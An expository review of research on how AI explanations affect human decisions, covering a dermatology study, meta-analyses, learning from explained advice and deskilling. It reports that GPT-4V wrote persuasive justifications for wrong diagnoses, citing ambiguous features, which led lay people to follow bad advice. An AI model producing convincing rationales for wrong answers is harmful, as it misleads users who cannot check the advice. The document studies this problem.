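People who know a subject should be harder to persuade with a bad argument. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) reports a study in which lay people and primary care physicians received AI advice about skin diseases. The 623 lay people each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten photographs and wrong about two.

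Participants saw one of four kinds of support. The basic version gave a prediction and the AI's confidence in it. The other three added a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can analyse images. The table shows the change in lay people's accuracy, in percentage points, with each kind of support.

| Support | All photographs | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
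|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations produced both the largest gain and the largest loss compared with the basic version, adding 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracting 6.5 points when it was wrong. The net effect was positive because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If people responded the same way to a less accurate AI, the basic version would be better for any AI that was right less than about 58% of the time.

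A separate model made the diagnoses, and GPT-4V wrote explanations to fit them, including the wrong ones. When the diagnostic model mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that the two halves of the mole did not match. Asymmetry is a real sign of melanoma, and the mole was somewhat irregular, so the explanation sounded plausible. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely invented features, but often cited ones that were ambiguous or only partly present. Lay people also trusted written explanations more than heatmaps or similar images when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor.

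The 153 physicians had the harder task of naming the disease in each photograph without a list of options. Without help, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points with the basic version and 17.7 with written explanations, but the difference between these gains was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Wrong advice barely affected their accuracy with either kind of support.

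Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians' expertise protected them. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports the lead author's view that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while lay people use the explanation to form an opinion.

This is plausible, but the physicians' accuracy is poor evidence for it. They gave so few right answers on their own that wrong advice could hardly lower their accuracy. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice without becoming less accurate.

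To compare people on the same task, the researchers also tested 320 medical students. More of the students than the physicians were "deferential", which Xu and colleagues define as giving right answers only when the AI was right. But someone who ignored the AI and could not diagnose the difficult cases would also fit this definition. The same problem affects their finding that deferential lay people were less accurate to begin with (65.8% against 72.5%). Each lay person saw only two wrong predictions, so a less skilled person was more likely to get both photographs wrong even without following the AI.

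Written explanations had one advantage for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely than it did without help. For lay people, written explanations made confidence match accuracy less closely when the AI was wrong.

Lay people do not always accept a bad explanation. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology reports* describes cases in which the person and the AI were both wrong at first, but the person reached the right answer after seeing the AI's explanation. The paper suggests that explanations can prompt people to reflect on their own decisions. If so, these explanations helped because people questioned them. The fluent arguments in the other experiments seem to have discouraged such questioning.

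### Possible remedies

One proposal is to ask users for their own judgment before showing them the advice. Xu and colleagues tested this by having some participants diagnose each photograph alone and then reconsider with the AI's help. The others saw the AI's advice first and then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders for either lay people (p = 0.65) or physicians (p = 0.57). Deferential participants were more common in most of the groups that saw the advice first, but the difference was not significant among lay people.

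Xu and colleagues overstate this when they call it "clear evidence" for asking for the user's judgment first. Everyone in He and colleagues' experiment also answered before seeing the advice, yet those shown explanations still abandoned most of their right answers when the system disagreed. Committing to an answer may encourage people to think, but they can still be persuaded to change it.

Other designs, known as cognitive forcing, make people work harder before they can accept advice. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which these designs reduced over-reliance but required more effort.

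Another approach is to show evidence for and against each option instead of justifying a single answer. Tim Miller, a computer scientist, has proposed a version called **evaluative AI**, in which the system helps people examine the evidence for and against their own decisions. He and colleagues based one chatbot's prompts on this idea. Participants named the three details that had influenced them most, and the chatbot encouraged them to compare these with those that had influenced the system. The prompts did not significantly change trust or appropriate reliance.

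That was a limited test of Miller's proposal. Participants still saw the system's recommendation, and the chatbot compared their reasons with the system's instead of setting out the case for and against each loan. Bansal and colleagues tested the proposal more closely in a pilot study with beer reviews. One group of 50 people saw the phrases that supported each answer. They were less likely to follow wrong advice than people who saw only the phrases supporting the AI's answer, but their overall accuracy was lower.

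Bansal and colleagues then tried to combine the benefits of both versions by highlighting both sides only when the AI was unsure. In one example, the AI wrongly classified a book review as positive with 62.7% confidence. Because the confidence was low, the display highlighted the most negative sentence as well as the most positive one. For both beers and books, the AI made eight errors in 50 reviews, and people saw both sides for seven of them. But this version did not significantly improve on showing only the AI's answer and confidence.

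Stating an AI's uncertainty, like explaining its weaknesses, can help by showing users which advice is more likely to be wrong. In Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, the AI was wrong about seven of the 25 reviews on which it was less confident and one of the other 25. Someone who judges 87% of the reviews in each group correctly could reach about 92% overall by following the AI only when it is more confident. However, the reviews on which the AI is less confident are probably harder for people too.

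Tentative wording helps people decide which advice to follow only if it varies with the reliability of the advice. The forecasting students who saw words such as "probably" saw them with all 30 forecasts, so the words could not help them decide which forecasts to change.

The evidence on showing uncertainty is more encouraging than the evidence on explanations. Marusich and colleagues report that people in their earlier experiment made better decisions when they saw a prediction with its uncertainty than when they saw the prediction alone. They also cite tests of warnings about language models, in which disclaimers that stayed on the screen tended to improve appropriate reliance, while some other warnings reduced over-reliance but made people slower. However, the lay people in Xu and colleagues' study who saw the AI's confidence and no explanation still lost 14.6 points of accuracy when the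 AI was wrong.

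## The average effect of explanations across experiments

Experiments on explanations have produced conflicting results, partly because they use different tasks, users and systems. A meta-analysis averages these results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Because experiments measure performance in different ways, the analyst first has to convert the results to a common scale.

The effect is usually measured as a **standardised mean difference**, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary within the groups. Suppose people who see explained advice get 72% of their decisions right, people who see the same advice without an explanation get 71%, and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points. The standardised mean difference is then 1/10, or 0.1.

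By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the better group outscores a random person from the other group about 53% of the time when the effect is 0.1, and about 64% of the time when it is 0.5.

### Why the comparison matters

Suppose in the same example people get 66% of their decisions right without any advice, and the system on its own gets 75%. With the same standard deviation, the effect of advice with explanations is 0.6 compared with no support, 0.1 compared with advice without explanations, and −0.3 compared with the system alone. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system would care most about the 0.6, but most of that gain comes from the advice, and the explanations add only 0.1.

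Four meta-analyses have made this kind of comparison. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled nine articles on advice given with explanations, and *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 27. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered 74 papers on people working with AI, with or without explanations. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, such as language models. The table gives each average effect with its 95% confidence interval.

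| Meta-analysis | Compared with the person alone | Compared with AI-only support | Compared with the better of person and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | – |
| Haag | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | – |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | – | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) | – | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

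All four found that people do considerably better with AI than without it. This gain may be somewhat inflated, since both analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that smaller experiments reported larger gains. That can happen when researchers publish mainly their successes. Haag found no such signs.

### Explained and unexplained advice

Haag's estimate of 0.09 comes from 68 comparisons with 7,706 participants. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of this size amounts to about one extra correct decision in 100. The estimate of 0.52, from the comparison with no support, is based on 4,589 participants.

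The earlier estimate by Schemmer and colleagues was almost the same size, but it came from only 11 comparisons with 999 observations, so they could not distinguish it from zero (p = 0.53). They also counted a display of the system's confidence as an explanation, whereas Haag counted a prediction with a confidence score as AI-only support. If showing confidence helps people, these definitions would make explanations look better in Schemmer and colleagues' analysis and worse in Haag's.

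Haag also graded the risk of bias in each of the 33 studies, using a checklist designed for randomised trials. Researchers often did not describe how they had assigned participants to groups, and often excluded participants after assigning them. Seventeen studies had a low risk of bias, 12 raised some concerns and four had a high risk. The average effect of adding explanations was 0.05 in the low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in the high-risk studies, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02).

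Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect drops from 0.09 to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06). The new interval, from −0.01 to 0.15, is almost the same as the old one, so the change in significance doesn't matter much. Both intervals are compatible with little or no benefit, and both rule out an average benefit near the 0.52 found for explained advice over no support. The low-risk studies alone provide little evidence that explanations improve accuracy on average (p = 0.38).

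The grades involve some judgment. Haag rated a study as low-risk if its only problem was that the researchers had not published their plans in advance, because doing so is uncommon in many of the fields involved. A stricter reviewer would have put fewer studies in the low-risk group.

### Types of explanation

Haag compared three types of explanation: feature attributions, examples of similar cases, and counterfactuals, which show what change to the input would alter the prediction. The counterfactual group also included rules that identify which details of the input are enough to determine the prediction.

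| Type of explanation | Effect compared with AI-only support | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Only feature attributions had an effect significantly above zero, but this does not show that they work better than the other types. Their interval lies almost entirely inside each of the other two intervals, and the differences between the types could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49).

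Haag suggests that a type of explanation may help with one task and hinder another, depending on how well it fits the thinking the task requires. In the maze experiments, a highlighted path reduced over-reliance but a list of directions did not, which supports this idea. The meta-analysis did not measure how well each explanation suited its task, so it could not test this.

### How much the experiments differ

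Even if explanations had exactly the same effect everywhere, experiments would report different results by chance. Analysts therefore calculate a statistic called *Q*, which adds up the squared distance of each result from the average, after allowing for the precision of each result. If chance were the only cause of the differences, *Q* would be about one less than the number of results. The share of the variation beyond what chance would produce is then

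*I*² = (*Q* − (*k* − 1)) / *Q*

where *k* is the number of results. For explained against unexplained advice, Haag had 68 results and a *Q* of 133.48, so *I*² is (133.48 − 67)/133.48, or about 50%. For explained advice against no support, it is 86%.

A prediction interval estimates the range in which the true effect in another, similar experiment would probably fall. It shows how far apart the true effects are, which *I*² does not, because *I*² is a proportion. When Schemmer and colleagues compared advice with and without explanations, their interval ran from −0.59 to 0.74. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, this ranges from a loss of about six percentage points to a gain of about seven. The interval is so wide partly because they had few results, but it means the average is a poor guide to what explanations will do in a particular system.

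When Haag removed the five most unusual results, *I*² fell to 15% and the average hardly changed, at 0.10. Haag concludes that a few unusual conditions caused most of the variation, but removing the results furthest from the average makes almost any set of experiments look more consistent. It would be more useful to know why those five were different.

The effect of explanations probably varies partly because the AI's advice is right more often in some experiments than in others. Explanations that make all advice more convincing, as the written ones did for lay people judging skin photographs, will appear helpful in an experiment with an accurate AI and harmful in one with an inaccurate AI. Haag could not test this because most studies did not report how often the advice was right or differed too little in this respect.

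Haag measured performance as the share of correct decisions, so a small positive average effect does not show that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

The standardised scale adds some variation. Vaccaro and colleagues noted in 2024 that some experiments estimated accuracy from as few as 15 images and others from as many as 500. Suppose people's true accuracy averages 70% with a standard deviation of five points, and explanations add two points. The standardised difference is about 0.37 if each person judges 500 images, but only about 0.16 if each person judges 15, because chance spreads the scores out much more when there are fewer images.

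### What Haag's analysis leaves out

Haag included only classification tasks in which each decision was either right or wrong, which excluded tasks such as forecasting a price or planning a sequence of actions. Haag also excluded experiments in which the same people used several kinds of support, because what they learned from one could affect how they did with the next. This rules out designs like the brain scan study's, in which each surgeon saw the prediction first and the heatmap afterwards.

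Haag also excluded 19 papers in which people had no explanation during the task. In some of these, people received the explanation afterwards, to help them learn for the next case. The estimate of 0.09 therefore covers explanations meant to help with the decision at hand, and leaves out some of the experiments most relevant to whether people learn from explanations.

The three types of explanation exclude arguments written by people or language models. For instance, Haag used only the program-computed explanations from the experiment with reviews and law school questions. The results may not apply to the fluent written explanations that many systems now produce.

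### Comparing people and AI with the better of the two

In a 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues measured synergy, or how far a person and an AI together outperform the better of the two alone. They analyzed 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination scored 0.23 below the better of the two alone.

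This comparison is not always relevant. Vaccaro and colleagues note that the law, ethics or safety may require a person to decide. A person may also be worth keeping if they prevent rare but disastrous errors, even if average accuracy is somewhat lower.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were more accurate, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was more accurate. The seven studies of clinicians described earlier showed the same pattern.

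Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with earlier experiments that varied the task but kept the design and the AI's accuracy the same.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had little basis for overruling the AI.

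Explanations made no significant difference to synergy, which averaged −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them. The gains over people working alone were 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore think researchers may want to focus less on explanations and more on other questions, such as how to divide a task between a person and an AI.

These figures are weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's, which come from comparing groups that did the same task with the same system in the same experiment. Vaccaro and colleagues' averages with and without explanations come partly from different experiments, so differences in tasks, users or the AI could hide a benefit or create the appearance of one.

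In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, AI that gave explanations was associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). However, the experiments with explanations may have used a better AI or tasks that people found harder, which could explain the larger gains. Vaccaro and colleagues also tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat these results as ideas for future experiments. They do not report a similar association between explanations and synergy.

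AI agents did most of the 2026 analysis, from finding the papers to extracting the figures. A second AI from a different developer checked the figures from 30 papers and found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The synergy estimate uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone.

### Explanations with and without outcome feedback

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, from December 2025, interprets the 2024 results differently, arguing that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to rely on the AI. Participants typically made about 30 decisions in a single session and never found out which were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback, and only three of those examined how people's use of the AI changed over time.

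The re-analysis divided the results by whether people had explanations and whether they had feedback. When people had both, average synergy was 0.30, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from −0.18 to 0.48. When they had explanations but no feedback, it was −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11). The estimated difference was 0.60 (0 to 0.94). In studies without explanations, it found no evidence that feedback affected synergy.

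This pattern may arise because explanations show people what the advice is based on, and feedback shows them whether it was right. With both, they might notice after enough cases that the system tends to be wrong when it relies on a particular detail. Someone who sees only the explanations cannot discover this and may instead find the advice more convincing.

However, none of the 74 studies randomly assigned who received feedback, so the result is a correlation between studies that also differed in other ways. The interval around the estimate for explanations with feedback also includes zero.

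The experiment with reviews and law school questions, for example, was one of the few that combined explanations with feedback, and it found synergy. But people and the AI were about equally accurate on its tasks, which makes synergy easier to achieve, and people did about as well without the explanations.

In Marusich and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o, explanations did not improve accuracy even though every participant received feedback. This also counts against a large benefit from combining explanations with feedback. But the experiment had no comparison group, so it could not show whether explanations would have done worse without feedback. Testing that would require randomly assigning people to receive explanations, feedback, both or neither.

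## What users learn from explained advice

Experiments on explanations usually measure the decision that each explanation accompanies. But an explanation can also teach users something that improves their later decisions, including those they make without the system. A doctor who keeps reading that gram-negative cocci suggest *Neisseria* may eventually make that diagnosis alone.

Users could learn about three things, and each needs a different test:

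- **The task.** The doctor gets better at diagnosing meningitis. Researchers can test this by taking the system away.
- **The system's errors.** The doctor discovers that the program is unreliable for patients who have already taken antibiotics. Researchers can test whether users get better at rejecting wrong advice.
- **Their own limits.** The doctor realises that they often miss a particular infection. Researchers can compare users' confidence with their accuracy.

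Someone can learn one of these without the others. For example, a student might learn a lot about medicine from a program and still trust the program in the cases it gets wrong.

### Systems built to teach

Clancey built GUIDON in the late 1970s to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. The student played the physician in a case that MYCIN had already worked through, asking for findings and proposing diagnoses. GUIDON compared the student's questions and conclusions with the rules MYCIN had used, and estimated from this which rules the student knew. It could then give a hint, ask about a rule or present one. Clancey kept the teaching methods separate from the medical rules so the same tutor could work with other sets of rules in MYCIN's format.

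Clancey found that MYCIN's rules lacked many of the medical reasons and much of the diagnostic strategy that a student needs. Students need the strategy because, unlike MYCIN, they can't search through hundreds of rules and have to know which diseases to consider first and what to ask next. Clancey's later program NEOMYCIN represented this strategy separately from the medical facts so that a tutor could teach it.

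A Bayesian network can also be used for tutoring. BANTER (Haddawy, Jacobson and Kahn, 1997) uses one to quiz users on which medical test to order. It makes up a patient, describes the history and findings in English, and asks for the best test to confirm or exclude a disease. If the user chooses badly, BANTER names the better tests and can explain why, using a method based on INSITE. Users need to know a little about probability but nothing about Bayesian networks.

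One of their examples is a 41-year-old woman with acute abdominal pain. BANTER explains that her age and tensed abdominal muscles are the main reasons why the probability of gallstones has risen from 12.8% to 22.7%. It then shows how each test result would change this figure. The two best tests are:

| Test | Probability of gallstones if positive | Probability if negative |
|---|---|---|
| CT scan | 98.7% | 5.8% |
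| Ultrasound | 60.1% | 1.6% |

Because their error rates differ, the CT scan is better for confirming gallstones and the ultrasound is better for excluding them, which may surprise a student who expects one test to be better at both. The figures imply that in this network a CT scan detects about 79% of gallstones and almost never reports any that aren't there. Ultrasound detects about 95%, but gives a false alarm for about 19% of patients without gallstones. BANTER's explanation omits these rates and describes both tests in the same words, as ones by which gallstones "are seen". A student can learn the right answer for this patient from the explanation, but has to work out the general principle.

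### The power-plant study

Emergencies in power plants are rare, so new operators have little experience of them and experienced operators may forget what to do. *Integrating Probabilistic and Knowledge-Based Systems for Explanation Generation*, by Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues, describes an assistant for training operators on a simulator. The trainee must use valves to restore a safe water level in a tank called the drum. An MDP supplies the best plan, and the assistant steps in when the trainee takes the wrong action or acts at the wrong time. It displays the right action, a reason for it, and a diagram of the plant that highlights the most important variable. In one example, the trainee should close the feed-water valve because the plant is not generating power.

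In *Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues (2008) tested the explanations on ten potential users with different levels of experience, divided into two groups. Both groups practised with the assistant, which suggested actions and pointed out errors, but only one group also saw explanations. Everyone then dealt with similar emergencies without the assistant. The researchers measured how many attempts users needed to reach the goal without errors. They report a significant difference in favour of explanations, but don't give its size.

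This design suits the question well, because both groups received the same advice during practice and took the test without help. But with only ten people of mixed experience, one or two unusually able operators could have produced the difference. The trainees also saw each explanation just after making a mistake, and people who receive advice before attempting a task may pay less attention to the reasons.

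An expert had written the explanations for this study, which took a long time, so Elizalde and colleagues worked on generating them automatically. The main step is to find the variable to highlight. The program changes one variable at a time, keeps the others fixed, and looks up the expected total reward, *V*, of each resulting state:

relevance of a variable = highest *V* − lowest *V*

Suppose changing only the power generation could move *V* between 20 and 90, and changing only the steam flow could move it between 60 and 85. Generation then has a relevance of 70 and steam flow has a relevance of 25, so the explanation should be about generation. If two variables tie, the program chooses the one whose changes would more often alter the best action. Elizalde and colleagues found that the program chose the same variable as the expert in all ten test cases. This suggests that it can choose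 a sensible topic for an explanation, but not that trainees would learn as much from its explanations as from the expert's.

### Learning the task from everyday advice

Most people consult a decision support system to get something done, and anything they learn about the subject is incidental. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, studied this **incidental learning** by showing participants two meals and asking which contained more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on a single fact, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat, and each fact came up in three questions. Participants answered the first and third questions alone and the second with some kind of support.

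Gajos and Mamykina measured learning as the improvement from the first question to the third, divided by the largest improvement possible, so someone who went from 50% to 60% would score 0.2. In each of three experiments, they compared one form of AI help with two kinds of feedback that participants received after answering without AI.

| Help from the AI | Learning with the AI | Learning when told only "correct" or "not quite" | Learning when also given an explanation afterwards |
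|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Recommendation and explanation, after a first answer | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation without a recommendation | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

When the AI recommended an answer, its explanations taught people no more than hearing whether they were right, even if they had already committed to an answer. When it gave only the explanation, people had to work out which meal the explanation favoured, and they learned about as much as people who got an explanation after answering. They also did much better on the second question than people without AI, so the AI still helped without a recommendation. A repeat of the third experiment with 270 new participants gave the same results.

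Gajos and Mamykina think people learned more without a recommendation because they had to process the explanation to benefit from it. This is plausible, but they tested each form of AI help in a separate experiment, so the comparison is indirect. The screen also drew more attention to the explanation when there was no recommendation. Since nobody received a recommendation without an explanation, the experiments can't show whether explanations add anything to what people learn from advice alone.

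The AI was always right, and its explanations were single facts that nearly revealed the answer. With more complicated advice, people might not be able to reach a decision from the explanation. Even in this simple task, people who enjoy demanding thought learned more from explanations alone (0.388) than people who enjoy it less (0.255).

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) compares different explanations of the same recommendation. Participants chose the best of seven types of exercise for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and the recommendation for her is pilates. An ordinary explanation lists everything that makes pilates suitable for her. A **contrastive explanation** compares the recommendation with an alternative.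 Here, the user reads that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

To predict what the user would choose, Buçinca and colleagues trained one model on the choices of an exercise expert and another on those of lay people. Both models score how well an exercise suits a character's fitness, goals and preferences, but they give these different weights. The program recommends the expert model's favourite and contrasts it with the lay model's favourite among the other exercises. It then finds where the two differ:

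difference on a feature = *w* × (*g*(recommended) − *g*(alternative))

Here *w* is the expert model's weight for the feature and *g* is how well the exercise suits the character in that respect. If two exercises suit Natalie equally well on a feature, the difference is zero and the explanation leaves that feature out. GPT-4 turns the remaining differences into sentences.

The 628 participants made five choices alone, 14 with one of five kinds of support, and five more alone. The AI was right on ten of the 14 supported choices. The table shows participants' scores on the last five choices, adjusted for their scores on the first five, and how often they followed the AI when it was wrong.

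| Support | Later score without AI | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the user's own first answer | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with the predicted answer | 47% | 58% |

People learned significantly more from explanations that contrasted the AI's answer with the one they were predicted to give than from ordinary explanations (p = 0.02). The difference was eight percentage points, or less than half a question on a five-question test. The two groups did about equally well while the AI was helping them. It is less certain that predicting the user's answer matters, because the advantage over contrasts with a random alternative was not quite significant (p = 0.09). Contrastive explanations are also shorter, which may have helped.

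The comparison with people who had no AI is less reliable. Buçinca and colleagues removed participants who scored below 20% on the supported tasks, but only from the groups with AI, which probably made those groups look better. Like Gajos and Mamykina, they had no group that saw recommendations alone. How competent participants felt was unrelated to how much they had learned, so asking users whether a system taught them anything is a poor substitute for testing them.

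### Learning when to rely on the system or oneself

Participants who saw contrastive explanations learned about exercise but followed wrong advice as often as those who saw ordinary explanations. The AI's errors were hard to spot because its wrong recommendations were the exercises that lay people were most likely to choose by mistake.

Outcome feedback might help users learn when a system fails, as the 2025 re-analysis suggested, but noticing a pattern of errors can take many cases. The meningitis program in the earlier example errs for 10% of patients who have not taken antibiotics and 60% of those who have. Among 20 typical patients, four will have taken antibiotics, and the program will make about four mistakes, two or three of them on those four patients. A doctor who learns the outcomes and sees antibiotics in the explanations might notice the pattern, though with so few errors it could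 also be a coincidence.

Explanations may be better at teaching people about their own limits. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) asked 149 German estate agents to predict the asking prices of four flats. For each flat, the agents could make the prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI without seeing its answer. Half had first seen graphs of how each feature, such as floor space, affected the AI's predictions in general. Nobody learned the true prices until the end.

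| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' expected accuracy | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Agents' actual accuracy | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Predictions delegated to the AI | 41% | 54% |
| Average error after delegation | €335,426 | €183,929 |

An estimate counted as accurate if it was within 10% of the asking price, and the agents greatly overestimated how often theirs would be. Explanations made them less confident but did not significantly improve their own accuracy. They then delegated more flats to the AI, and they seem to have chosen better which ones to delegate, since the average error also fell on the flats they priced themselves. This improvement disappeared when they had to decide whether to delegate before seeing a flat's details, which suggests that they had not simply become better at pricing flats. They were also no better at guessing what the AI would predict.

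A second experiment gave similar results. In it, 152 people who worked in finance or insurance predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. Explanations reduced the gap between expected and actual accuracy from 11.8 to 4.2 percentage points, and joint accuracy rose from 63.2% to 66%. Confidence fell more on loans that people usually find hard to judge (from 67.5% to 61.0%) than on easier ones (from 69.8% to 66.2%). The drop on easier loans was a mistake, since people tend to judge about 80% of those correctly.

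The explanations mainly affected people who thought the AI reasoned differently from them. Seeing that the AI gives weight to something they had ignored may make people doubt their own method. But almost anything that lowers confidence will improve the self-assessment of overconfident people, and von Zahn and colleagues did not test whether misleading graphs would have had the same effect. Explanations that lowered confidence would harm people who already doubted themselves too much.

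Better self-knowledge also did not make the agents good at dividing the work. The AI's average error on all the flats was €113,524, so the predictions would have been more accurate if the agents had delegated every flat to it. But then the agents would have had no more practice at pricing flats.

### Loss of skill

Users can read the reasons for an answer without practising the skills needed to work it out, such as recalling what they know, choosing a method, and noticing and correcting mistakes. A doctor who follows a program's advice for 100 patients may read 100 good explanations without once making a diagnosis from scratch. If the doctor's skill declines as a result, the usual argument for explanations also becomes weaker, because it assumes that users know enough to recognise bad advice.

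*AI as Teammate* (2026), which discusses medical training, defines deskilling as the decline of an existing skill through long disuse. Most experiments on learning with AI last less than a day, so they address a separate problem, the failure to acquire a skill in the first place. Evidence that professionals lose established skills has to come from workplaces. Buçinca and colleagues cite a case in which a loss of accounting skill became apparent only after an organisation stopped using the fixed-asset management system it had relied on for years.

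*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the best-known medical evidence, a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. After hospitals introduced AI that helps to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, experienced doctors working without it found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of colonoscopies, down from 28.4% before. However, the patients before and after the change differed in ways that affect this rate, and the study covered only 19 doctors and did not report how long they spent looking. The number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

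Even if they had, the colonoscopy study compares AI with no AI, so it doesn't show whether explanations speed up or slow down the loss. The same is true of the experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), in which 124 people worked on logic puzzles that required putting six objects in the right order. In the middle part of the experiment, some participants could give up a few points for a hint that revealed one object's position without giving a reason.

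When people later worked without help, those who had bought hints placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, and those who had bought none placed 3.86. Weaker players may have bought more hints, so the comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. From the first part to the last, people who never had access to hints improved by 1.95 objects per minute, and those offered cheap hints improved by 1.32, a difference that was not significant at the usual level. The two groups ended up about equally accurate, but the group offered cheap hints took 112 seconds per puzzle and the group without access took 92.

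Wu and colleagues also found that people improved more if they spent more of their time working alone before asking for a hint. After the researchers controlled for this, the number of hints made no clear difference. If the relationship is causal, people can use a system often without losing the benefit of practice, provided they try each problem first. This fits the power-plant study, where trainees acted before they saw an explanation, but fits less well with the food experiments, where people who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation still did not learn from it.

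Language models make it easy to get an answer without first attempting the problem. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which high-school students practised mathematics with unrestricted access to ChatGPT. They did better than other students during practice but worse in a later exam without ChatGPT. A version that gave hints but withheld full solutions prevented this drop in exam performance.

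In their own experiment, Maier and colleagues had people practise fractions and then take a six-question test without help. Some practised with an AI assistant that explained how to approach each problem but gave the complete answer only on request. They scored 62%, compared with 65% for those who practised without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). Fewer than 40% of those with the assistant ever asked for a complete answer, which may be why it did little harm. People who asked for more answers did worse on the test, though they may already have been worse at fractions.

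In one of the other studies that Maier and colleagues review, people learned more when they could get explanations from a language model than when they had only the answers. In another, people who used a model to get explanations understood more afterwards, and those who used it to generate solutions understood less. In the cooking game described earlier, players who had seen the purpose of each recommended action also planned better once the advice stopped. Together with the power-plant study, these results suggest that explanations can make up for some of the lost practice. They don't show that people who receive explained advice learn as much as they would by doing the work themselves.

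*AI as Teammate* considers deskilling fairly simple to reverse in principle, by restoring the practice the AI replaced. For example, an organisation could have doctors diagnose some patients before seeing any advice, though this would take time and might reduce accuracy. Maier and colleagues tried a milder approach, showing some participants a short description after each problem of how they had used the assistant and what this meant for their practice. These participants asked for fewer complete answers. The two groups given this feedback scored 67% and 64% on the test, compared with 62% and 58% for the two groups that used the assistant without it. The improvement was significant in the planned one-sided test (p = 0.03), but its 95% confidence interval just includes no effect. Even with the feedback, people did only about as well as those who had practised without AI.

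## Finding faults in models built by hand

Explanations can also show the people who build and maintain a system where its domain model is wrong. This is easiest when experts and programmers wrote the model by hand, because people can then understand and dispute each rule, probability or reward.

### From wrong advice to a wrong premise

Suppose the meningitis program advises treatment for *Neisseria* in a patient who had brain surgery a week ago. A specialist suspects *Acinetobacter*, a bacterium common in hospitals that can look like *Neisseria* under a microscope. If the specialist tells the developers only that the advice is wrong, they can't tell which fact or rule in the program caused the error.

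The specialist therefore asks for the reasons. The program displays the gram stain, the organism's shape, and the rule that connects them to *Neisseria*, so the specialist can consider each one separately. The laboratory has repeated the stain and confirmed the shape, so the specialist suspects the rule, which does not account for recent surgery.

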